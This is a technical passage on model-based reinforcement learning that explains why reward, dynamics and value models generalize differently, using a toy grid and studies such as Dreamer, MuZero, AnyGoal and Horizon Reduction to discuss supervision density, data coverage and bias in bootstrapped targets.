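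Rebalancing made a large difference on some tasks. On two hard robot-arm tasks, pushing and assembly, the rebalanced agents succeeded more than 75% and 90% of the time over five runs each, while DreamerV2 learned nothing useful. Success also rose by 28 and 50 percentage points on two tasks from another robot benchmark, RLBench. Those tasks gave dense rewards, so a low reward weight can be a problem even when rewards are plentiful. On a set of Atari games with limited practice, rebalancing raised the average score of DreamerV3, the next version, from 108% to 136.5% of the human level. DreamerV3 uses a different reward loss, but on RLBench that loss was still about a hundred times smaller than the observation loss.

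Scores improved little in Crafter, the game in which Lee and colleagues found that DreamerV3's reward model missed most sparse rewards. Ma and colleagues attribute the small gain to Crafter's clear pictures and distinct objects, which make it easy for a model to record what matters. The reward model may still have improved, because in Lee and colleagues' experiments better reward detection didn't raise the Crafter score either.

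The reward weight can also affect the dynamics loss. In one benchmark, the colors, backgrounds, lighting and camera position change at random in every episode. DreamerV2's dynamics loss on a running task diverged with default weights and converged with rebalanced ones. Ma and colleagues argue that rebalancing let the model ignore distracting details and learn the transitions that mattered for the task. That may be an improvement, but it also means that the two transition models were predicting different things. A latent state without the background is easier to predict, so a lower dynamics loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents the environment more accurately.

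### What a measured gap can show

Suppose a researcher trains DreamerV2 with the default loss weights, tests it in new scenes, and finds that reward errors rise more than image errors. The reward function may be harder to generalize, or the shared latent state may mostly encode what helps to reconstruct images, leaving little room for what helps to predict rewards. Ma and colleagues' results make the second explanation plausible, because changing one loss weight on the same data was enough to correct reward predictions.

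Their results don't show how the weight affects the generalization gap, because the reward errors of 0.379 and 0.416 come from test data with the same distribution as the training data. In principle, a higher reward weight could narrow the gap by making the latent state record the relevant objects, or widen it by making the latent state keep only what predicts the training reward. In the grid, the second kind of latent state would record little besides the agent's distance from the top right corner.

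Repeating a comparison with several reward weights makes it more convincing. If the component gap in the grid were 46 points at a weight of 1 and 10 points at a weight of 100, the weight would account for most of the gap. If the gap stayed near 46 points at every weight that let the reward model learn the training task, the weights would be an unlikely cause.

Training the reward model and dynamics model as separate networks would remove the need to choose loss weights, which affect the reward model's performance when the network is shared. But the reward model would then no longer learn from image prediction, so it would have even less supervision. An experiment that uses only one of these arrangements measures the components only under that arrangement.

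### A dynamics model without next-state targets

If thin targets put the reward model at a disadvantage, a dynamics model that learns from equally thin targets should also generalize badly. MuZero, an agent that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, provides a test. Its dynamics model takes a latent state and an action and produces the next latent state and a reward. During training, MuZero runs the model forward for several steps along a recorded game and compares three predictions with their targets at each step. The reward target is the reward received, and the policy target is how often MuZero's tree search tried each action. The value target is the sum of the rewards over the next several steps plus a value estimate from the search, so it is partly bootstrapped. No part of the loss compares the predicted state with the actual next state.

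The idea behind this is value equivalence, which holds that a model is good enough for planning if it predicts the correct values, whatever else it gets wrong. In the grid, for example, the cells (5, 6) and (6, 5) are both nine moves from the marker. In both, every move earns nothing and the best moves are up and right. This remains true after the agent makes the same moves, up to three, from each cell. If training looks three steps ahead, a model that stores the two cells as the same latent state makes no error on any reward, value or policy target. But when the marker moves to (1, 10), the first cell is eight moves from the goal and the second is ten. A model trained to predict the next cell would still represent the two cells differently.

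*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the accuracy of MuZero's learned model in 30 agents trained on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 trained on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 trained on the Atari game Breakout. The test compared the total discounted reward that the model predicted for a chosen sequence of actions with the total from the real environment. The difference between the two totals combines errors in the predicted states with errors in the predicted rewards.

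For the agent's own behavior policy, which had collected their data, the models' error was close to zero over the first steps but grew steadily up to the longest horizon used in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). So the models were not fully value equivalent even for that policy.

The error also grew in all three games as the actions became less typical of the behavior policy. He and colleagues evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were very inaccurate for the better policies that the agent learned later. This limits planning,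 because a search can't reliably find a good policy if the model doesn't predict that the policy is good. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

To see how much the errors matter, He and colleagues had the agents plan with the learned model and with a perfect one. They removed the value network from the search so that its estimates couldn't make up for a bad model. MuZero normally searches mainly among actions that its policy network favors. Without this guidance, planning with the learned model worked to some degree in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the guidance, planning with the learned model improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than planning with the perfect model did, and it gave no improvement in Breakout. The guidance helps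 partly because it keeps the search among familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate.

The experiment shows that a dynamics model can also generalize poorly, but it doesn't establish that thin supervision is the cause. Unlikely action sequences are also rare in the training data, so a model trained to predict full next states might have failed on them too, and He and colleagues did not train one for comparison. They suggest that models trained on losses with a richer signal, such as image reconstruction, may generalize better when data are scarce, but they leave this hypothesis for future work.

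### Adding richer targets to MuZero

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) added self-supervised targets to MuZero in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. These targets come from the recorded observations instead of the rewards. One version was trained to reconstruct the image, a contrastive version to tell real later frames from unrelated ones, and a self-predictive version to predict the agent's own later latent states. The researchers tested these agents in two kinds of new situation.

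The first was new layouts, tested on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that generate their levels automatically. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played unseen levels. Each game's rules, including what earned a reward, stayed the same across levels. The scores below are averages over the 16 games, scaled so that 0 is the minimum possible score and 1 is the maximum.

| Agent | Score on new levels |
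|---|---|
| Q-learning, which learns values without a model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a MuZero-style model as an extra training target | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, redrawing images | 0.57 |
| MuZero, contrastive | 0.63 |
| MuZero, self-predictive | 0.64 |

All three kinds of richer target helped, but by different amounts. Reconstructing images helped least, even though it has the most target values. A target's usefulness therefore depends on what it makes the network represent as well as on how many values it contains.

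Better scores on new levels could reflect better learning overall, since an agent that plays the training levels well will usually play new ones better too. Anand and colleagues checked this by comparing agents that did equally well on the training levels. Those with self-supervised targets generally did better on the new levels, which is evidence of a smaller generalization gap. They also tried to reconstruct images from the original MuZero's latent states, without letting this affect its training. In the maze game Chaser, its current latent state contained the character's position, but the states it predicted for later steps had lost the precise position. The predicted states of an agent trained to reconstruct images kept it.

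The self-supervised targets made almost no difference with only 10 training levels but helped considerably with 100 or more. The richer targets therefore needed varied data, and researchers who equalized supervision density on a narrow dataset could wrongly conclude that density is unimportant.

The second kind of new situation was new tasks. The researchers used Meta-World, the benchmark that also supplied Ma and colleagues' lever and handle tasks. The agents trained on 10 or 45 robot-arm tasks and then attempted tasks with different reward functions, at first without any further training. These are the success rates:

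| Test | MuZero | MuZero, redrawing images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| New tasks, after training on 10 | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| 45 training tasks | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| New tasks, after training on 45 | 17.7% | 18.5% |

Redrawing images made no noticeable difference here. After 10 million further steps of training on the new tasks, the agents that redrew images had slightly higher success rates than those that did not, 97.5% against 94.1% and 81.7% against 76.7%. They did no better on Anand and colleagues' measure of how quickly the agents learned the new tasks.

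The results probably differ because the two tests change different things. A new Procgen level contains familiar objects in a new arrangement, so a latent state that records the objects accurately contains the information needed to predict reward and value. A new Meta-World task changes which outcomes earn a reward, and a more detailed representation of the robot's surroundings doesn't reveal the new goal. In the grid, the Procgen test is like training with the marker in many cells and then putting it in a new one, while the Meta-World test is like keeping the marker but rewarding the agent for reaching the opposite corner.

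Anand and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak transfer to new tasks. The training data may be too concentrated on the old tasks to give an accurate model of everything the new ones need. Learning from rewards may make the model favor features that matter only to the old tasks. In further training, the agent still has to discover the new reward, and its memory of 15 frames may be too short to work out the task. Only the second explanation is about how the model is supervised. The results therefore suggest that richer targets can reduce a gap caused by new layouts, but there is less reason to expect them to help when the reward function changes.

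Neither part of the study reports separate errors for the dynamics model and the reward model. The scores show that the whole agent generalized better, but not whether the gap between the two models narrowed.

### Two recent comparisons

Ma and colleagues found that more emphasis on rewards improved a model's predictions of what would happen. Hansen and Wang (2026) found no such benefit in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They built their own version of Dreamer 4 with 350 million parameters and trained its dynamics model without rewards for 180,000 steps on videos of 200 simulated control tasks from the MMBench2 dataset. They then trained two copies for another 30,000 steps, one only on dynamics and the other also with a reward model whose loss could change the dynamics model's parameters.

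The two copies ended up almost the same. Hansen and Wang found that the predicted video beat repeating the last frame by 3.01 decibels without the reward loss and by 3.14 with it. To test whether the models used the actions, they also gave them wrong actions, which multiplied the prediction error by 1.67 without the reward loss and by 1.62 with it. Three internal signs of unreliable predictions barely changed either.

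Several differences from Ma and colleagues' experiment could explain the result. The dynamics model had already trained for six times as long without rewards. Its encoder was frozen, so the reward loss couldn't change how it represented each image, unlike in DreamerV2. Hansen and Wang also divide each loss by a running estimate of its size, so the lack of effect is probably not due to a tiny reward loss. Their video measure averages over the whole picture, and a rising lever may change only a few pixels, so a model could improve on the details that matter for the reward without a visible change in the score.

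The comparison also tests only whether rewards improve the dynamics model, on new recordings of the 200 familiar tasks. It doesn't include the reward model's error, so it provides no evidence on whether reward predictions generalize worse than dynamics predictions.

*RoboScape-R* found that rewards from a large world model stayed sensible in a new scene where a separate reward module failed. It also shows how a shared network can supply a reward. The system uses two world models. The first takes a written instruction and the starting image, and generates a video of the task until it predicts that the task is done. The last frame becomes the goal image. The second takes the robot's actions and predicts what the camera will see. The agent gets a dense reward for how closely the predicted image resembles the goal image, plus a reward of 1 when the second model predicts that the task is done.

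The dense part of this reward needs no reward labels. It relies on a general measure of image similarity and on what the first model has learned about how finished tasks look. The other part uses labels, because both models learn to predict a "done" signal, which is much like a sparse reward. Each model trains on the sum of its image loss and its "done" loss, so the rare "done" signal shares a network with dense image prediction, as the reward does in DreamerV2.

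The world models trained on more than 300,000 simulated attempts, half of them deliberately imperfect, at four tasks in 80 scenes. The paper reports that, outside the training domain, policies trained in this way did 37.5% better on average than the baselines. That result is useful for building a working robot, but it doesn't compare the reward predictors on equal terms, because their training data differ and only one of them shares a network with image prediction.

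A fairer test would be to train the separate module on the same attempts and "done" labels, and give it the world model's latent state as input. If its rewards were still unreliable in new scenes, the cause would more likely be how the reward is computed than the data.

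## Which states and actions the data cover

Two components with equally informative targets and equal loss weights can still differ in how well they generalize, because one component's training data may cover the test situations better than the other's. A model trained on two examples of a move has less information about it than one trained on two hundred. Experimenters need a way to measure coverage before they can equalize it between components.

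### The coverage ratio

One measure compares how often each pair of state and action occurs in the test with how often it occurs in the training data, and keeps the worst case:

coverage ratio = the largest value, over all (s, a), of test frequency of (s, a) / training frequency of (s, a)

A ratio of 1 means the training data match the test exactly. If the test includes a pair that never occurs in training, the ratio is infinite.

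The toy grid has 400 pairs of cell and move, if we treat the goal cell like any other for simplicity. Suppose the behavior policy drifts toward the marker so strongly that 200 of these pairs receive only 1% of the 50,000 transitions. Those 200 pairs share 500 transitions, so each occurs about 2.5 times, while each of the others occurs about 250 times. If the test samples all 400 pairs equally, each pair makes up 0.25% of the test. A rare pair makes up only 1% ÷ 200, or 0.005%, of the training data, so its coverage ratio is 0.25 / 0.005 = 50.

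The ratio limits how far a component's error can rise. No pair counts more than 50 times as heavily in the test as in training, so

error under test conditions ≤ 50 × error under training conditions

A dynamics model reaches this limit if it has learned every common state-action pair and no rare ones. It is wrong on 1% of fresh steps from the behavior policy and 50% of test steps, so its generalization gap is 49 percentage points.

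The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. With 5 million transitions from the same policy, it would still be 50, but each rare pair would occur about 250 times, which is plenty. With 50,000 transitions, about 16 of the rare pairs would never occur if visits were independent. Comparisons of components should therefore report the counts as well as the ratio.

Poor coverage of the same pairs can also hurt one component more than another. In the grid, only two pairs earn a reward: moving right from (9, 10) and moving up from (10, 9). If the behavior policy always enters (10, 10) along the top row, the data omit the second pair. The dynamics model then lacks one pair in 400, while the reward model lacks half of the pairs with nonzero reward. If the policy instead never visits the bottom left quarter of the grid, a tabular dynamics model has no data for 100 pairs, while a reward model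 that predicts zero there by default is correct on all of them.

Components may also train on different selections of the same recordings, as Dreamer 4's reward and dynamics models do, so their coverage ratios can differ on the same test.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

Data have marginal coverage if they include every state and every action, and joint coverage if they include every state-action pair. Suppose the grid is colored like a chessboard, and the agent moves only left or right from white cells and only up or down from black ones. Over time it visits every cell and uses every move, so marginal coverage is complete. But half of the 400 state-action pairs never occur, so the coverage ratio for a uniform test distribution is infinite.

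A dynamics model can still get all the missing pairs right if it treats columns and rows separately. The agent's new column depends only on its old column and the move, and the same is true of rows, so there are 40 facts to learn about columns and 40 about rows. Every column and every row contains cells of both colors, so the data include all 80.

The reward doesn't split in this way, because a move to the right is rewarded only when the column is 9 and the row is 10. If (10, 10) is white, then (9, 10) and (10, 9) are both black. The data include the upward move into (10, 10) from (10, 9) but not the rightward move from (9, 10), whose reward can't be inferred from separate facts about columns and rows. A reward model that took the next cell as its input would get both right, since both moves end in the same cell. The choice of inputs can therefore affect how well a component generalizes to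 new combinations.

Dynamics models can have the same difficulty. *AnyGoal* builds eight test tasks from four standard ones by changing the goal but not the physics. In Push-T, for example, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, and in expert recordings it nearly always heads for the block when far from it. The test task Avoid-T requires the agent to steer around the block instead. Statistical checks confirm that only the combinations of states and actions are rare in the training data.

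To test whether the image encoder was the cause, the researchers also trained dynamics models that received the true positions of the objects instead of the encoder's output. When the new task involved only free movement, planning with these models worked as well as on the original task, or better. When it involved contact with an object, planning was consistently worse, and prediction errors were often 10 to 1,000 times larger.

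This may be because free movement splits into simple parts, as the grid splits into columns and rows, while the result of touching a block depends on the positions of both the robot and the block. The researchers make a similar argument and show that a model can handle a new combination if each part of the dynamics depends on only a few variables, the data cover those variables, and the model has learned each part correctly. They leave open how to ensure that a model learns the right parts.

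Models given images did worse than models given the true positions, and sometimes failed where the others' performance did not drop. A new combination of familiar positions can produce an unfamiliar image, which the encoder may represent wrongly before the dynamics model predicts anything. In one navigation task, where the images were also familiar, prediction errors were lower on the new task but planning from images was worse, so a small prediction error does not guarantee that an agent can use the predictions.

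### How much better coverage helps a dynamics model

Hansen and Wang argue that most failures of learned dynamics models come from poor coverage. Their MMBench2 dataset has 260 training episodes for each of its 200 tasks, but episodes range from 25 to 1,000 steps, so the 20 tasks with the most data supply 26% of the video frames and the 20 with the least supply 0.7%. A test that weights tasks equally gives the 20 smallest tasks about a tenth of the total weight, which is about 14 times their share of the training frames.

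The researchers developed three signals that a prediction is unreliable. The first measures how much a predicted state changes when it is turned into an image and encoded again. The second measures how much the prediction shifts while the model refines it, and the third measures how much it varies between random seeds. They divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, since fast scenes raise all three. On 9,000 held-out video sequences, larger values went with worse predictions (rank correlation of about 0.80).

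That correlation links the signals to the errors, but it links neither to coverage, because the signals measure the model's own inconsistency. The evidence about coverage comes from maps of four tasks, which show the first signal concentrated where the training data were sparse, and from two experiments that changed the data.

Hansen and Wang trained the encoder and the dynamics model for 30,000 more steps each, sampling tasks equally instead of frames. The predicted video improved by 0.88 decibels over the base model. The improvement was 0.68 decibels when they balanced the data only for the dynamics model and 0.42 when they balanced it only for the encoder. The model also became more sensitive to actions, mostly because of the dynamics model's training. Balanced sampling adds no new recordings, so at least some of the model's errors came from how often each task appeared in training.

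The other experiment used 10 tasks the model had never seen. For each one, the researchers collected 50 episodes in several ways, then trained the encoder and the dynamics model further on the new data and similar data from 10 familiar tasks. The table shows how much better the predicted video was than repeating the last frame, and how well an agent did when it planned with the model. An agent that acted at random scored 0.118.

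| New training data | Video quality (dB) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen where the first signal was high | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Without new data, the predicted video was far worse than a still image. Much of this failure came from the encoder, which reconstructed images well on familiar tasks but badly on new ones. When the researchers froze the encoder and updated only the dynamics model on the random-action data, the video still scored −11.29 decibels. Such an encoder failure could raise the error of every component that shares the encoder.

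Training on random actions improved video quality by about 15 decibels but lowered the task score from 0.276 to 0.228. The score averages only three episodes per task, so the drop may be due to chance. Hansen and Wang point out that a random policy doesn't guarantee broad coverage, and that success in a task depends on a narrow set of situations, which random actions may rarely reach. Half of the test video came from experts and half from human play, which favored models trained on those sources. The coverage ratio depends as much on the test as on the training data, so different tests can rank the same datasets differently.

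### When the reward model carries over and the dynamics model doesn't

*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) trains an expert policy in a simulator for robots that later move to the real world. It then records episodes that switch between the expert and earlier, worse versions of it, with short bursts of random actions. The recordings therefore include mistakes and recoveries as well as successes, which leaves fewer poorly covered regions where a planner could exploit the model's errors.

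They train an encoder, a dynamics model, a reward model and a value function on these recordings. All of them get dense supervision, since the simulator can compute a reward at every step and the expert's value function supplies the value targets. On the real robots, they update only the dynamics model, using 15 to 30 minutes of real data. The robots improved on four tasks, including inserting a peg and walking on a slippery slope.

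The reasoning behind the freeze is that real friction and contact differ from the simulator's, while the goal stays the same. The reward model and value function also don't have to be exact, as long as they rank better states above worse ones. For a peg and a hole, they only need to score states higher when the peg is closer to the hole or better aligned with it.

This is evidence that reward and value models can transfer well when they have dense targets and varied data. It doesn't show that they generally transfer better than dynamics models, because the move to the real world changes only the dynamics, the reverse of moving the marker in the grid. The main results also describe the performance of whole robots, so they don't rule out that a frozen reward model good enough for planning has a larger error than it had in simulation.

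### One change in coverage, two components

A direct comparison would change the coverage of the training data and measure the effect on two components. The closest test comes from a study of a different question, *Beyond Validation Loss*. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) found that a robot policy trained to imitate demonstrations can, late in training, keep its average success rate while losing the ability to succeed from some starting positions.

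As an extreme example, suppose one policy succeeds half the time from every starting position, while another always succeeds from half the positions and never from the rest. Both have an average success rate of 50%. But if each gets ten attempts from every position, recordings of the first will include at least one success from about 99.9% of positions, and recordings of the second from only 50%.

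In two simulated robot-arm tasks, Threading and Mug Cleanup, Sun and colleagues compared the final version of each policy with an earlier version, from the same training run, that succeeded from more positions. They used each version to collect new episodes, added both the failures and the successes to the original demonstrations, and trained other models on the two datasets.

The researchers trained the dynamics models on 200 demonstrations and 1,000 new episodes. The models predicted the output of a frozen image encoder up to three steps ahead, and the researchers tested them on held-out episodes from policies at many stages of training.

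The other component was a critic, a value function that takes an action as well as a state. At each held-out state, the critic scored eight action sequences. The researchers estimated how good each sequence was by running the simulator 16 times from that point and counting successes. They checked how often the critic ranked a pair of sequences correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Data from earlier policy | Data from final policy |
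|---|---|---|
| Dynamics error two steps ahead, Threading | 0.1033 | 0.1059 |
| Dynamics error two steps ahead, Mug Cleanup | 0.1275 | 0.1291 |
| Critic's correct rankings, Threading | 53.4% | 52.1% |
| Critic's correct rankings, Mug Cleanup | 58.9% | 54.7% |

With broader data, the dynamics error was 2.5% lower on Threading and 1.2% lower on Mug Cleanup, and the critic's accuracy was 1.3 points higher on Threading and 4.2 points higher on Mug Cleanup. Sun and colleagues also trained dynamics models for a real robot that pushes a block, and the data from the earlier policy again improved predictions, by 1.1 decibels. They report no critic for that task.

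Whether coverage matters more for the critic than for the dynamics model depends on how the critic's gain is expressed. On Threading, the critic's share of wrong rankings fell from 47.9% to 46.6%, a relative reduction of 2.7%, close to the 2.5% for the dynamics model. Measured as accuracy above guessing, the same change is a rise from 2.1 points to 3.4, or about 60%. The dynamics model's squared error in an encoder's output has no natural equivalent of guessing, so there is no obvious reason to prefer either figure.

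The two tests also differ in difficulty. The critic had to rank alternative actions from the same state, while the dynamics model predicted the next states in recorded episodes. Some of the critic's apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference answers, because a success rate from 16 attempts can easily be off by ten points. Neither test includes the error on fresh data from the training distribution, so we can't calculate a generalization gap for either component. The experiment shows that coverage can affect both, but not which one it affects more.

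### When two reward functions fit all the data

Covering more of the agent's positions and moves doesn't show whether the reward depends on the marker or the corner. Even if the behavior policy visited all 400 position-move pairs in the grid equally often, giving a coverage ratio of 1 on a test with the marker in its usual corner, the "marker" and "corner" reward models would both fit every label. Reward-free exploration has the same limit, because the agent can't move the marker.

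The platform game CoinRun, in which agents learned to run to the end of the level, has this problem on a larger scale. The game generates its levels automatically, so an agent can train on a huge variety of platforms and obstacles and learn to get past new ones. But as long as every coin is at the end of its level, the agent can't tell from the training data whether the reward is for reaching the coin or the end, however varied the layouts are.

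The full state of the grid includes the agent's cell and the marker's cell, so there are 100 × 100 × 4 = 40,000 combinations of agent cell, marker cell and move. The training data cover at most 400 of them. On a test with the marker elsewhere, the coverage ratio is infinite for both the dynamics model and the reward model. Only the reward model is likely to fail, though, because a network that ignores the marker still predicts movement correctly but gets the reward wrong.

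A ratio computed over complete states therefore can't explain the difference between the two components. The difference depends on whether the data vary the inputs that affect the true answer. *AnyGoal* makes this argument about parts, and here it applies to a whole component.

Putting the coin in a random place in some CoinRun levels, or moving the marker in some episodes of the grid, would create cases where the two reward functions disagree. This may work, since wider experience removed the failure in Shah and colleagues' game with apples and monsters.

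A few such cases may not be enough, though. Suppose the marker is in a random cell in 2% of the grid's episodes. About four of the 200 rewards in the dataset are then outside the corner. A reward model that has learned "reach the corner" misses those four, so its mean squared error is 4/50,000, or 0.00008. That is a fiftieth of the error of a model that always predicts zero, so correcting it would barely reduce the training loss. A large network could also remove the error by memorizing the four exceptions. Drawing these episodes more often during training would strengthen the signal, but four examples leave many other rules possible, since they might, for instance, all lie in the top half of the grid.

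The same ambiguity affects a value function. In the training data, the value of a cell falls with its distance from (10, 10), which is both the marker's position and the corner. If the marker moves to (1, 10), a value function that has learned distance from the corner still gives (3, 7) a value of 0.63, although the marker is now five moves away and the correct value is 0.81. It gives (9, 10) a value of 1, when the correct value is 0.70.

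The same mistake about the goal's location produces very different error rates in the two components. The corner reward model is wrong on four of the 400 pairs, the two entrances to the old goal and the two entrances to the new one, so it is 99% correct on a uniform test despite placing the goal in the wrong corner. The corner value function is wrong at practically every cell, because no cell is equally far from both corners. An experimenter who found a small gap for the reward model and a large one for the value function might attribute the difference to how value functions learn, when both gaps come from the same mistake about the goal.

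### A dynamics model that ignores the action

Dynamics models face a similar ambiguity when the behavior policy is predictable. Suppose the agent always moves right from (3, 7). "The move decides where the agent goes" and "the agent always drifts right from here" then fit the data equally well. In general, a dynamics model can do well on its training data by predicting the average result of the policy's usual actions:

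average prediction for s′ = sum over actions a of [probability that the policy takes a in s × probability of s′ after a]

If the policy moves right 97% of the time in a cell and makes each of the other three moves 1% of the time, a model that ignores its action input and always predicts a step to the right is wrong on 3% of the policy's steps there. If a tester tries all four moves equally often in that cell, the model is wrong on 75% of the test steps. The coverage ratio within the cell is 0.25 / 0.01 = 25, and 25 × 3% is exactly 75%.

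*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much evidence about actions a dataset contains, using the mutual information between the action and the next state, given the current state. This is the number of bits that knowing the action adds to a prediction of the next state. Away from the walls of the grid, each move leads to a different cell, so the measure equals the entropy of the policy's choice of action. It is 2 bits if the four moves are equally likely, about 0.24 bits for the 97% policy, and zero if the agent always moves right.

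They prove that knowing the action can't improve a learned model's predictions by more than this amount, and they treat this as a limit on any model trained on the data. But the proof only covers predictions on the same mix of states and actions that defines the measure. It explains why training on expert data does little to correct a model that ignores actions, since ignoring them barely worsens its predictions on that data. It doesn't rule out a model learning the effects of rare actions and predicting them correctly in a different test.

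Their own experiment in Four Rooms, a small grid world of connected rooms, is an example. The agent can go forward, turn left or turn right, and the researchers tested the model on every state and every command. After training on 150 expert trajectories, the model mostly predicted whatever the expert would have done, regardless of the command. After training on 300,000 trajectories from the same kind of expert, it responded to commands almost perfectly. The expert chose its actions with a little randomness, so the larger dataset contained many more examples of unusual actions, though in the same proportion. The improvement therefore came from the number of these examples, and more data would not have helped without that randomness.

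More data doesn't always solve the problem at a practical scale. Bateman and colleagues also trained models on a simulated robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block. They scored how many pixels of the arm's tip the model drew correctly over 33 frames, when the test actions came from a weak imitation policy. With 3,000 expert episodes the score was 0.267, and with 300,000 it was only 0.275. Adding 500 episodes to the smaller set, with actions chosen to reveal effects that the existing data left unclear, raised the score to 0.485.

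The extra episodes helped less with the block itself. When the test policy pushed the block away from its target, the score for the block was 0.190 with 3,000 expert episodes, 0.201 with the extra 500, and 0.282 with 300,000. Bateman and colleagues trained one model per dataset, so the small differences could be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that a dataset can cover one part of the dynamics well and another part poorly.

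Other studies have found signs of the same failure. *AnyGoal* changed the action while keeping the state fixed, and found that the models' predictions changed less in regions where the experts' behavior was most predictable, such as the approach to a narrow passage between two rooms. A small change isn't necessarily an error, but a model that relies on the experts' habits would also produce one. Hansen and Wang count a model as ignoring actions if giving it the wrong ones raises its error by less than 10%. On their unseen tasks, wrong actions raised the base model's error by only 12%, compared with 142% after the model had trained on human play.

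A little randomness in the behavior policy will resolve the dynamics ambiguity given enough data, because a single step to the left from (3, 7) shows that the agent doesn't always drift right. Random moves can't resolve the reward ambiguity, so the experimenter has to move the marker.

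## Noise and bias in value targets

Even if the marker moved between episodes and the data covered every pair of cell and move, the value function would still have worse targets than the dynamics and reward models. The data record the next cell and the reward directly, but value targets are estimates that are noisy, biased or both.

### Two kinds of target

The Monte Carlo target is the return the agent actually collected from a state onward, while the bootstrapped target, as before, estimates everything after the first reward:

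Monte Carlo target = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

bootstrapped target = r₀ + γV̄(s₁)

Training on bootstrapped targets is called temporal-difference (TD) learning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a Monte Carlo target can be computed only after the episode ends, while a bootstrapped target is available after every step.

The Monte Carlo target is also noisy. If the behavior policy reaches the marker in 20% of the episodes that begin in a certain cell, and there is no discounting, each return is either 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The average of n returns has a standard error of 0.4 / √n, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 1,600 episodes. But moves in the grid are deterministic, so a single recorded move right from (3, 7) is enough to determine the next state and reward for that move.

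If the 200 rewards in the dataset came from 1,000 episodes that all began in that cell, the standard error would be about 0.013. If the episodes began in 100 different cells, with ten in each, the standard error for each cell would be about 0.13, ignoring any data from episodes that began elsewhere and passed through it.

Monte Carlo returns also measure the value of the wrong policy, the one that collected the data. In the grid, the correct undiscounted value is 1 in every cell because a shortest route always reaches the marker, but the wandering policy's returns average 0.2 in this cell. More episodes would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error. A bootstrapped target avoids this problem because it uses only one recorded step and can be computed as if the agent then follows the better policy.

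### How errors travel

The cost of bootstrapping is that an error in the estimate for the next state enters the target, multiplied by the discount:

error in target = γ × error at next state

In the earlier example, the estimate for (4, 7) was 0.40 instead of 0.66, which made the target for (3, 7) about 0.25 too low. Averaging doesn't help, because all 1,600 copies of the transition give the same target. The estimate for (4, 7) has to improve first, and it depends on the cells closer to the marker. With a table and complete data, repeated training eventually removes these errors, but this isn't guaranteed with a neural network.

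The training loss can be small even when a value estimate is far off. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) considers a fixed chain of states with a known value at the end and no discounting. The error in the first state's value is exactly the sum of the residuals along the chain, where a residual is a prediction minus its bootstrapped target. Suppose each of the ten predictions between (3, 7) and the marker is 0.02 above its target. The training loss is only 0.0004, but the estimate for (3, 7) is 0.2 too high. If the residuals were instead independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical error would be √10 × 0.02, or about 0.06.

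An n-step target is a compromise that adds up n recorded rewards before it uses an estimate. With a chain of H steps and a training loss of L, the paper's approximation for the first state is

squared value error ≈ (H / n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

Here A measures how much worse the recorded actions are, on average, than the policy's own. With larger n, fewer residuals accumulate, but more of the behavior policy's mistakes enter the target. For example, if the agent moved right, left and right again from (3, 7), the three-step target is 0.95³ × 0.66 = 0.57 instead of 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.63, even with a perfect estimate for (4, 7), because the detour adds two steps of discounting.

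Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this accumulation on a simulated combination lock. The lock has H states in a row, and in each one, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared one-step and 64-step targets on data that covered the whole problem. As H grew from 256 to 4,096, performance fell faster with one-step targets than with 64-step targets, and the one-step value estimates had large errors.

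They also trained four standard offline methods on simulated robot tasks with up to a billion transitions. To make the test as fair as possible, they gave the agents the true state instead of images and removed goals that might require generalizing beyond the data. No method solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely on the hardest. Enlarging the best method's networks to 591 million parameters was not enough, but n-step targets substantially improved the results. Biased targets can't be the whole explanation, though, because two of the four methods do not use TD learning. Park and colleagues argue that long tasks also make the policy harder to learn.

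### Why a maximum picks overestimates

Q-learning trains a value function that takes the action as a second input, usually written Q(s, a). Its target assumes that the agent will choose the best next action:

Q-learning target = r + γ × (largest Q̄(s′, a′) over actions a′)

A maximum over noisy estimates is too high on average. From (4, 7), moving up and moving right are equally good. If each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability, the larger one is 0.1 too low a quarter of the time and 0.1 too high otherwise, so on average it is 0.05 too high. The other two moves can only raise the maximum. If each of the nine cells between (3, 7) and the marker added 0.05, the discounted errors would raise the target for (3, 7) by about 0.35 above its correct value of 0.63.

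Random errors shrink with more data about the moves concerned, so the overestimate shrinks too. But if the behavior policy never moves left from (3, 7), no target corrects the network's estimate for that move. An estimate of 0.9 would be the maximum and pass to the neighboring cells, and more data from the same policy wouldn't remove this bias. A reward model can also be wrong about a missing move, but its training never uses that prediction as a target.

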